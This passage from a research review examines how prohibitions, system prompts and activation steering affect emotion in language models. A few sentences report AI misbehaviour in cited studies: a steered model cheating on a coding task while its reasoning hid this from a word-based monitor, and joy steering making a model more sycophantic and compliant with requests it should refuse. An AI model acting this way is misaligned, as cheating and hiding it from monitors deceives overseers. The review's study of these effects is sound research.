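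| Unrelated | 0.299 | 12.3% |

The zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because the analyses of the suppression conditions excluded replies that used a forbidden word. The suppressed condition has 375 replies, compared with 408 in the absent condition. If all 33 missing replies broke the rule, the model named the forbidden concept about 8% of the time, not much less than when nobody had forbidden it.

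In matched comparisons, suppressed replies were slightly closer to the concept than replies in the absent condition, by 0.012, which is a tenth of the effect of asking for the concept. For example, when told not to mention self-harm, the model often wrote about crisis management and psychiatric care. The researchers interpret this as the forbidden concept leaking into the text.

However, the replies written under "do not mention flowers" were even closer to the concept of a white bear, also by a statistically significant margin. Some of the apparent leakage may therefore come from adding any prohibition to the prompt. The comparison is slightly biased against the leakage hypothesis, because the researchers removed replies that named the concept when it was forbidden but kept them when something unrelated was forbidden. Still, the study does not show that forbidding a subject makes a model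 write more about it than forbidding something else does.

Ramnauth and Scassellati are cautious about comparing models with people. In a true white bear effect, a forbidden concept would be *more* recoverable than one the model has been asked to include, and they did not consistently find this. They also note that their evidence is correlational, so the lingering representation might help the model follow the instruction or simply accompany it.

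### Text between a prohibition and the reply

People's attempts to suppress a thought are most likely to backfire under mental load. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, tried to create a similar load in nine models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B, using 5,000 prompts. Each prompt sets a topic (such as farm animals), forbids a word ("sheep"), and continues with up to 1,024 tokens of other text (about cows and pigs, for example). The researchers measured how likely the model was to produce the forbidden word next.

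There were three kinds of filler text. Semantic filler was related to the topic, syntactic filler was grammatical but had little content, and repetition restated the surrounding text without the forbidden word. Mann and colleagues report that semantic filler caused the strongest rebound and repetition the weakest, but their detailed results are more mixed. Semantic filler caused the most total rebound across all lengths in five of the nine models, and repetition caused the least in six. In Bloom-560M, repetition caused the most.

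Their definition of rebound is a bigger problem. They calculate it as

rebound = log₂ p(short filler) − log₂ p(longest filler)

where p is the probability of the forbidden word. If "sheep" has a probability of 1/64 soon after the prohibition and 1/1,024 after the longest filler, the rebound is −6 − (−10) = 4 bits. But models tend to repeat words they have just read, so "sheep" might be just as likely soon after an instruction to *mention* sheep. The measure cannot distinguish a prohibition that backfires from an ordinary recent mention. Mann and colleagues also define a score that compares each prompt with a version lacking the prohibition, but their published rebound figures do not use it.

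The measure also makes it hard to see how rebound could grow with longer filler, as the paper's abstract claims. Average rebound at the longest lengths is zero by definition, and in eight of the nine models it had fallen to half its peak within the first quarter of the range. The filler resembles a delay more than a mental load, because it puts distance between the instruction and the reply, whereas a person rehearsing nine digits has to do two things at once.

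Mann and colleagues then disabled the attention heads of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to see how each affected the probability of the forbidden word. Most made little difference, and about 15 to 20 heads accounted for at least 80% of the total rebound effect. The heads that most strongly reduced the word's probability were mainly in layers 8 to 13, and those that most strongly increased it were mainly in layers 12 to 17.

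These layers overlap with those in which Ramnauth and Scassellati found extra attention to forbidden concepts in a closely related model, but the same heads may not be responsible. Even if they are, a head that attends more to a forbidden word might be helping to suppress it or just copying it. Mann and colleagues' measure may mostly reflect that a word was mentioned recently, so some of their amplifying heads could be general copying heads unrelated to prohibitions.

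### Where a prohibition takes effect

A better comparison is between the same question with and without the prohibition. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) made this comparison using 2,500 questions for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Both versions of the prompt required a one-word answer, and one also forbade the obvious answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France.

How often the model broke the rule depended on P₀, the probability it gave the word without the prohibition. Rana fitted the relationship as

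p(violation) = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 P₀)

where σ converts any number into a probability. A word with P₀ = 0.1 would slip out about 6% of the time, and a word with P₀ = 0.9 about 39% of the time. The task is unusually hard to obey, because most of the questions have only one good answer.

Naming the forbidden word sometimes made it more likely, which is known as the white bear effect. The prohibition raised the word's probability in 27% of the questions where the model's top answer broke the rule, and in 13% of those where it didn't. More often, the prohibition lowered the probability too little or barely changed it, so the white bear effect explains only a minority of this model's failures.

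Attention did not explain the difference between failures and successes. The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so the high figure for failures is not good evidence for the white bear effect. However, Rana averaged over all the heads in a layer, so a few specialised heads could still matter.

Successes and failures differed only in the last six of the model's 28 layers. For words with P₀ of at least 0.8, they looked alike without the prohibition, both ending with a probability above 0.9. With the prohibition, the probability ended at 0.86 in failures and 0.22 in successes. To test whether these layers carry the instruction's effect, Rana copied activations from the run without the prohibition into the run with it, at the position where the model chooses its answer. Copying at any of the first 18 layers had no effect. In successes,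 copying at the last layer raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.38, so replacing the late activations undid much of the suppression. In failures, copying at late layers lowered the probability by up to 0.15, which suggests that the prohibition had made the word more available in those layers.

Rana changed activations at only one position, so earlier layers may still matter at other positions, such as the words of the instruction. But the result shows that a model can avoid a forbidden word largely by adjusting its output at the end. If an instruction not to sound angry works the same way, it could remove the anger from the reply after any harm to the calculation has occurred.

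### A system prompt to stay calm

The forbidden subjects in these studies were things and topics rather than emotions. In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) combined emotion probes with a system prompt about emotion, so their study looks like the missing experiment on emotion.

Zhang and Zhong collected about 400,000 short texts. Most were Reddit comments, and the rest included neutral comments that a model had rewritten to express emotion and comments that it had invented. Qwen3-32B sorted the texts into anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and neutral. They then trained probes to predict these labels from the activations of seven smaller Qwen3 and Llama models.

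Their probes used the last token of the prompt. In the chat format assistants use, this token is the same whatever the user writes, so it contains no emotional vocabulary. Accuracy at layer 0 was therefore 14%, which is chance for seven categories. It rose to 78% halfway through Llama 3.2-3B and 80% three quarters of the way through Qwen3-4B, then dropped slightly by the final layer. Probing the last token gives better evidence of an emotional representation than probing an average over all tokens, because anything the probe detects at that position must have arrived there through attention.

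Another language model, Qwen3-32B, assigned the labels, and they are imperfect. In one published example, it gave the label "sadness" to a message that calls someone amazing and has six exclamation marks. The accuracy figures therefore measure agreement with Qwen3-32B more than agreement with what the writers felt.

Zhang and Zhong also trained a probe to identify the user's emotion from the model's activations at any point in its reply, and tested it up to 400 tokens in. The emotion remained detectable for hundreds of tokens. Anger and fear lasted longest, while joy, surprise and disgust faded sooner.

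A probe could detect the user's emotion during the reply even if the model has no lasting mood, because the model can still retrieve the user's message through attention. The reply also contains clues, since an apology several paragraphs long implies that the user is unhappy. Running the same reply through the model without the user's message would show how much the probe can detect from the reply alone.

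For the experiment with system prompts, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2-3B answered the test messages under three conditions: no system prompt, "You are very emotional", and "You always remain calm and composed". Qwen3-32B then classified the emotion of each reply. The table gives the share of angry, fearful and sad messages that received a reply with the same emotion:

| Model and system prompt | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
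|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, none | 18% | 40% | 56% |
| Qwen3-4B, calm | 6% | 32% | 51% |
| Qwen3-4B, emotional | 9% | 48% | 95% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, none | 16% | 37% | 49% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, calm | 14% | 42% | 51% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, emotional | 20% | 50% | 82% |

The calm prompt cut angry replies to angry messages by two thirds in Qwen but hardly changed them in Llama, where fearful replies became slightly more common. Zhang and Zhong describe its overall effect as minimal and suggest that the models sound composed and professional by default. The emotional prompt had a much larger effect, mainly making the models sound sad. Only about 15% of the replies classified as sad under that prompt answered sad messages.

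Zhang and Zhong say in their abstract that simple system prompts can influence the models' *internal* states, but their results do not show this because they report no activations under the calm or the emotional prompt. They measured the user's emotion inside the model and, separately, the effect of a system prompt on the reply. The calm prompt also asked the model to speak in a certain manner rather than to disregard the user's feelings, and they did not test whether it changed any decision.

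The code and data are public, so other researchers could run the same probes under the calm prompt. If Qwen's probe identified angry users as well as before while angry replies fell from 18% to 6%, the prompt would have changed the model's expression but left the representation largely intact, much like suppression in Gross's experiment. A drop in the probe's accuracy during the reply would be harder to interpret, because calmer replies give the probe fewer clues to the user's mood. It would be better to probe the last token before the reply, when the model has not yet written anything.

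## Changing emotional state directly by activation steering

A prompt that induces an emotion in a model also changes the text it reads, so a different answer could be a response to the words alone. Activation steering can change the model's activations while keeping the text the same. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) uses this method to test whether valence that doesn't appear in the text still affects a later choice. An instruction to ignore emotion would have to overcome this kind of influence too.

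### Two zones with identical descriptions

To build a valence vector, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write short first-person passages. There were 56 for each of four positive states (contentment, absorption in a task, relief and serenity) and four negative ones (distress, frustration, weariness and dread), plus 96 neutral passages. They ran these through each model, averaged the activations at its middle layer, and calculated

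v = (I − UᵀU)(h̄₊ − h̄₋)

Here h̄₊ and h̄₋ are the average activations for positive and negative passages, and the rows of U are the ten main directions in which activations vary across neutral passages. The formula resembles the one for the emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5, except that it contrasts good states directly with bad ones. Subtracting v therefore pushes a model towards distress rather than neutrality.

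In each session, the model made six visits to each of two zones with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, and wrote a few sentences about its experience each time. The researchers steered it only during visits to one of the zones. They then switched the steering off, asked which zone it would continue in, and measured its preference as

m = log p(steered zone) − log p(other zone)

A margin of 0 means no preference, and a margin of 1 means the model is about 2.7 times as likely to name the steered zone.

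Under negative steering, OLMo-2-32B described a silence that seemed to crush its chest. Under positive steering, it described birdsong and a brook. The model preferred the zone with the pleasanter description. Because the words alone could explain this preference, Berg and Kaiser processed the same transcripts again without steering, which gave the model a fresh KV cache. The preference that remained came from the words. With the original cache, the preference depended more strongly on the steering, so the cache held information that the words did not.

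That extra effect might still have depended on the emotional text, for example if models favour a zone whose description matches their internal state. In a second design, the model therefore wrote all its descriptions without steering. The researchers then ran the finished transcript through the model again and added the valence vector only at one zone's tokens. The text was identical at every dose and steering was off when the model chose, so only the cached keys and values differed.

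In one of these sessions, positive steering raised the margin from 1.78 to 3.53, which means the model went from being about 6 times as likely to choose the steered zone to about 34 times as likely. It named the same zone both times, so the change didn't show in its answers.

Over 160 such sessions, OLMo's preference rose steadily with the dose. Berg and Kaiser show the effects for the individual models as curves, without giving a single number for each, but the pattern was clear in five of the seven. They set the full dose for each model at roughly the strongest level that left its writing coherent:

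| Model | Full dose, as a share of typical activation length | Effect of hidden valence on choice | Word-for-word recall at higher doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-32B | 30% | Clear | Stable |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 30% | Clear | Stable |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | Clear | Stable |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% | Clear | Stable |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 70% | Clear | Worse |
| Qwen3-32B | 30% | Not robust | Stable |
| Gemma-3-27B | 15% | Not robust | Worse |

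In the recall test, most models still remembered what the zones were like after steering, which suggests that the cache can hold a passage's emotional tone somewhat separately from its content. Gemma tended to avoid the steered zone regardless of the direction of steering. Qwen3-32B responded to valence in a version with no descriptions, only zone names and empty replies, so the effect is not entirely absent in that model.

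Random directions of the same length had much smaller effects in most models, averaging near zero. So did vectors for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small, and fast versus slow, in the five models with a clear effect. The effect changed sign when the final question was which zone to avoid, which rules out the explanation that steering just makes a zone's name more likely to appear in the answer.

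### What the model stores

The full doses are large, and ordinary emotional text may move activations much less. But in the three models tested at lower strengths, the effect was still detectable at 1/32 of the full dose, which for OLMo is about 1% of the typical activation's length at each token. The zones are also meaningless, so the model has no other reason to prefer one, and a small bias can determine its choice. The same bias may matter less when an agent decides on a refund, because it has rules and facts to go on.

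The stored valence seems to be tied to the zone more than to the visitor. In one experiment, a character called Maya visited the zones, and the researchers steered the model only on the passages about her visits. In OLMo, the effect on the model's own choice was 1.08 times as large as when the model itself had visited. The ratio was 1.01 in Qwen2.5-32B and 0.99 in Llama. When Maya and the model visited in the same conversation, the ratios for OLMo and Qwen2.5-32B fell to 0.88 and 0.80. This looks more like an association with the zone, which the model retrieves when the zone comes up, than like a lasting mood. A model could similarly associate a customer's anger with an order number, which could affect a decision about that order many steps later.

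Berg and Kaiser also built mixed key-value caches, with keys from the steered run and values from the unsteered one, or the reverse. Keys accounted for most of the effect in Llama, values for most of it in Qwen3-14B, and both mattered in OLMo. An instruction that only redirected attention might therefore work better in some models than in others.

The link between hidden valence and choice comes from training. The researchers gave the same transcripts and steering vector to four versions of OLMo from successive training stages, with 80 runs for each. Steering had a small effect on choices in the base model, and this effect grew mainly during direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. The valence vector hardly changed, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.995 between any two stages, so the base model already represented valence before later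 training strengthened its effect on choice.

In a separate test, the researchers gave OLMo a tool to cancel the steering they had imposed, without telling it what the steering did. OLMo cancelled full-strength negative steering on about 35% of turns, positive steering on 4% to 5%, and random steering on about 7%. The test did not separate the effect of hidden valence from the effect of the words OLMo had written under steering, so OLMo may partly have been reacting to its own gloomy text.

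### The instruction nobody has added

None of these conditions told the model to disregard its visits. A researcher could easily test such an instruction by keeping the same caches and changing only the last message. One version would ask for a choice as before, and another would first say that the model's experiences in the zones are irrelevant. Since the added sentence comes after the visits, any change in the effect would have to come from how the model uses the stored keys and values.

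Suppose the steered zone's margin rises by 1.5 at full dose without the instruction and by 0.3 with it. The instruction would then be making the model use the hidden valence much less. If the margin instead fell by 0.5 with the instruction, the model would be overcorrecting. A second version with the instruction in the system prompt could also change what the model stores, because the layers above the steered one would process each visit with the instruction in context. Both versions would need the control sentences described earlier.

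The reversal with "avoid" gives some reason to expect the instruction to have an effect. The same cache pushed the model towards a zone under one question and away from it under another, so the final message does influence how the model uses stored valence. But the model would have to discount a hidden preference that has no source in the text, whereas a model told to ignore a customer's insults can identify the insults. Failure in this experiment would therefore not prove that instructions fail with ordinary emotional text.

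The choice should also have a right answer. For example, the user might need the zone with a working lift. Otherwise, a model that obeyed the instruction would have no basis for choosing.

### Emotion from a prompt and emotion from a vector

In the gambling experiment by Tak and colleagues, steering had smaller and less reliable effects than assigning an emotion in the prompt. They compared the two methods on other decisions too, mostly with Qwen3-4B reasoning before it answered, and the results differ in kind as well as in size:

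| Decision and emotion | Usual finding in people | Emotion in the prompt | Emotion by steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain sum or gamble, fear | Fewer gambles | Almost no gambles at any payoff | Fewer gambles, but more when the payoff is better |
| Even chance of a gain or a loss, fear | Losses weigh more | Rejects every gamble | Wants an extra gain before risking any loss |
| Known or unknown odds, sadness | Less avoidance of unknown odds | Slightly more avoidance | Less avoidance |
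| Welfare payments, anger | Lower payments | No consistent change | Higher payments |

Steering gave more graded results that often looked more like human results, though its effect on welfare payments was the opposite of the effect seen in humans. Neither method removed the model's unusual tendency to set lower prices for selling an object than for buying it. Both slightly reduced how consistently the model's choices followed basic rules of rationality, such as preferring A to C if it prefers A to B and B to C.

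The model's written reasoning suggests why the methods differ. When prompted, the model reasoned calmly about what a frightened person would do, but under steering the reasoning itself sounded frightened. Tak and colleagues call these "thinking about emotion" and "emotional thinking". If the model uses an emotion as a premise, it can drop it when a later instruction says to, like any other premise. Under steering there may be no such premise to drop. A user's anger is probably an intermediate case, since the model can read it in the text but isn't told to act on it.

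Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, tested steering in a wider range of models. They did not induce emotions by prompt, so their study bears on only half of the comparison. They steered 23 models, with 270 million to 4 billion parameters, in scenarios based on seven strategic games. In the ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. They built the emotion vectors from people's descriptions of emotional events, and measured the average shift in decisions as

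drift = E[ |yₑ − y₀| / R ]

Here y₀ is the decision without steering, yₑ is the decision with it, and R is the range of possible decisions. If a player can return between 0 and 10 coins and steering changes the amount from 4 to 7, the drift is 0.3. A second score, aligned drift, is positive if the shift is in the direction that studies of people would predict and negative if it is in the opposite direction.

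When the models reasoned step by step, their average drift ranged from 0.13 to 0.39, but their aligned drift never exceeded about 0.07. Steering changed many decisions, mostly without making them more like an emotional person's. Random vectors produced slightly more drift than the emotion vectors in all 23 models. Most of the drift must therefore come from disturbing the activations at all, so drift scores are weak evidence of an emotional effect. Aligned drift is better evidence. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, it was 0.061 for emotion vectors and 0.008 for random ones. The effect was clearest in responses to ultimatum offers.

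Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased drift in 18 of the 23 models. In the Qwen3 family, drift was greater when the reasoning was longer and contained more emotional words. Tak and colleagues similarly found that emotion affected decisions more when models reasoned first, although reasoning made unsteered models more rational. Telling an agent to think harder therefore does not necessarily protect its decisions from emotion, though both findings concern induced emotions, not users' messages.

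### Auditing the model's reasoning

Lin and colleagues also tried to reduce the shifts. They trained a simple classifier on the words in the models' reasoning to flag decisions that emotion had probably affected. Given one decision of each kind, it ranked them correctly 81% of the time. The model then received a further prompt asking it to reflect on each flagged decision, while the other decisions stood. The drift fell in all five models tested:

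| Model | Drift without audit | Drift with audit | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.283 | 0.264 | 7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.196 | 0.179 | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.297 | 0.284 | 4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.239 | 0.221 | 8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.246 | 0.237 | 4% |

More than 90% of the drift remained after the audit. Aligned drift hardly changed, so the audit seems to have corrected shifts in every direction about equally. Random vectors cause just as much drift, so the audit may have corrected general disruption more than emotional bias.

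The reflection prompt is the closest these experiments come to instructing a steered model, and its small benefit is not encouraging. The prompt comes after the model has written a page of reasoning influenced by the steering, all of which it can still attend to. The audit also works only if the problem shows in the reasoning. When steering towards desperation made Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheat on a coding task, its reasoning stayed even in tone, and a classifier that looks for telltale words could easily have passed it.

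### Less emotion is not always better

Sun and colleagues steered the 17th layer of Qwen3-8B along valence, arousal and dominance (the sense of being in control), on scales from −10 to 10, where 0 means no steering. They found that emotion did not simply make the model worse. Performance often rose and then fell along a scale, or fell and then rose.

On problems with correct answers, accuracy was highest at moderate settings. An arousal of +3 improved it by 4.7% over no steering. The best valence setting was positive on easier tasks but closer to neutral on harder ones. In safety tests, a valence of −3 cut the risk of harmful output by 52.7%. A dominance of +6 cut it by 68.3%, but also made the model give more stock refusals.

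They then built an agent with separate modules for planning, judging and carrying out tasks. It completed the most tasks at a valence of −3, an arousal of +3 or a dominance of +3, with gains of 16.0%, 16.7% and 28.0% over no steering. Slightly negative valence also gave the most workable plans, but the module that chose the final answer did best at a valence of +3, so no single emotional setting was best for every module. Steering affected the module that carried out the plans least, since it mainly ran tools.

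These gains are probably overstated, because they come from the best of several settings, and the best of several noisy results tends to look better than it is. The general pattern has more support. On a logic test, replacing the features selected for valence with random ones reduced the variation in performance from 34.1% to 3.4%, so the rise and fall on that test was not just a result of disturbing the model.

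The setting of 0 doesn't remove any emotion the model already represents, so the study does not show how a model would perform without representing any emotion. It does show that reducing a negative emotion doesn't necessarily help, and that a moderate change can help even when a larger one does harm.

### Subtracting an emotion

To use steering against affective context, a developer would subtract an emotion vector while the model reads the user's message. The simplest way is to take away a fixed amount, as in h′ = h − αv. Suppose the anger reading is 2.0 for a furious message and 0.2 for a calm one. Subtracting 1.8 brings the furious message down to 0.2, but it also brings the calm one down to −1.6, well outside the normal range. It is safer to set the reading to a chosen level c:

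h′ = h − (v · h − c)v

Here v has length 1. With c = 0.2, both messages end up at 0.2 along v. The model's other information about each message does not change at that layer, including any trace of anger in a different direction.

Activation steering has some advantages over an instruction. It changes the keys and values that the model stores for the insults, which an instruction placed after them cannot do. It doesn't activate the concept of anger by mentioning it, and it doesn't depend on how well the model follows instructions. Unlike neutralisation, it leaves the user's words unchanged.

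Berg and Kaiser came close to testing subtraction. They let a model write under steering, then rebuilt the cache from the same text with the steering reversed. Negative steering could make the model reject a zone it had described in pleasant terms, so hidden valence can outweigh the emotional tone of the text. This suggests that subtraction could work, but also that it could easily overshoot. The experiment did not test whether removing an emotion restores a correct answer. A researcher could test this by subtracting the "disgusted" vector while a model reads the problem about Elvis and checking whether it goes back to answering 54.

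The most obvious cost is less coherent text. In Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, the researchers compared ways of adding emotion to Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o judged whether each reply expressed the intended emotion and scored the writing out of 5. These are some of the results:

| Method | Replies with the intended emotion | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
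| No emotion added | – | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Prompt, medium intensity | 74.6% | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| Prompt with examples, high intensity | 87.3% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Vector at layers 16 and 17, strength 3 | 50.3% | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Vector at layers 16 and 17, strength 5 | 74.5% | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Vector at all layers, strength 0.55 | 72.7% | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Vector at all layers, strength 0.80 | 92.4% | 2.4 | 1.7 |

Steering vectors allowed finer control over intensity, but a prompt produced the same share of emotional replies and better writing. Strong steering at every layer produced the most emotional replies but nearly ruined the text. Removing an emotion might need weaker steering than adding one, since the aim is to return to an ordinary state, but this study did not test removal.

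Steering can do more damage in a long conversation. *Improving Activation Steering* (2026) describes how a model stores its steered activations in the KV cache and reuses them on later turns, so that a small disturbance builds up and the dialogue gradually loses coherence. The same persistence lets hidden valence affect a later choice. If an agent read one angry message under steering, its cache would keep the altered entries after the steering stopped.

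The right layer is also hard to choose. Lin and colleagues steered Qwen2.5 models one layer at a time and checked whether the model then named the intended emotion as its own. Even at the most effective strength, it did so for happiness in only 29 of 88 layers and for fear in only 7. Venkatesh found that bad news has its main effect in early layers, so by the middle layers, where most of these studies intervene, a model may already have used the emotion to build other representations that the subtraction doesn't change.

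Changing a model's emotional state can affect its behavior in unintended ways. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues steered Llama towards joy, it corrected fewer false claims in users' questions and complied with more requests that it should have refused. Steering towards anger made its language more toxic but slightly improved its protection of private information. Subtracting distress along an axis like Berg and Kaiser's adds positive valence, so it risks similar side effects to steering towards joy.

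Subtraction could also remove a signal the model needs, such as the rise in the "terrified" vector when a prompt describes a dangerous dose of Tylenol. Subtracting the vector does not distinguish fear in the wording from fear that the facts justify. An instruction can at least state this distinction, by telling the model to disregard the user's tone but act on any sign of danger.
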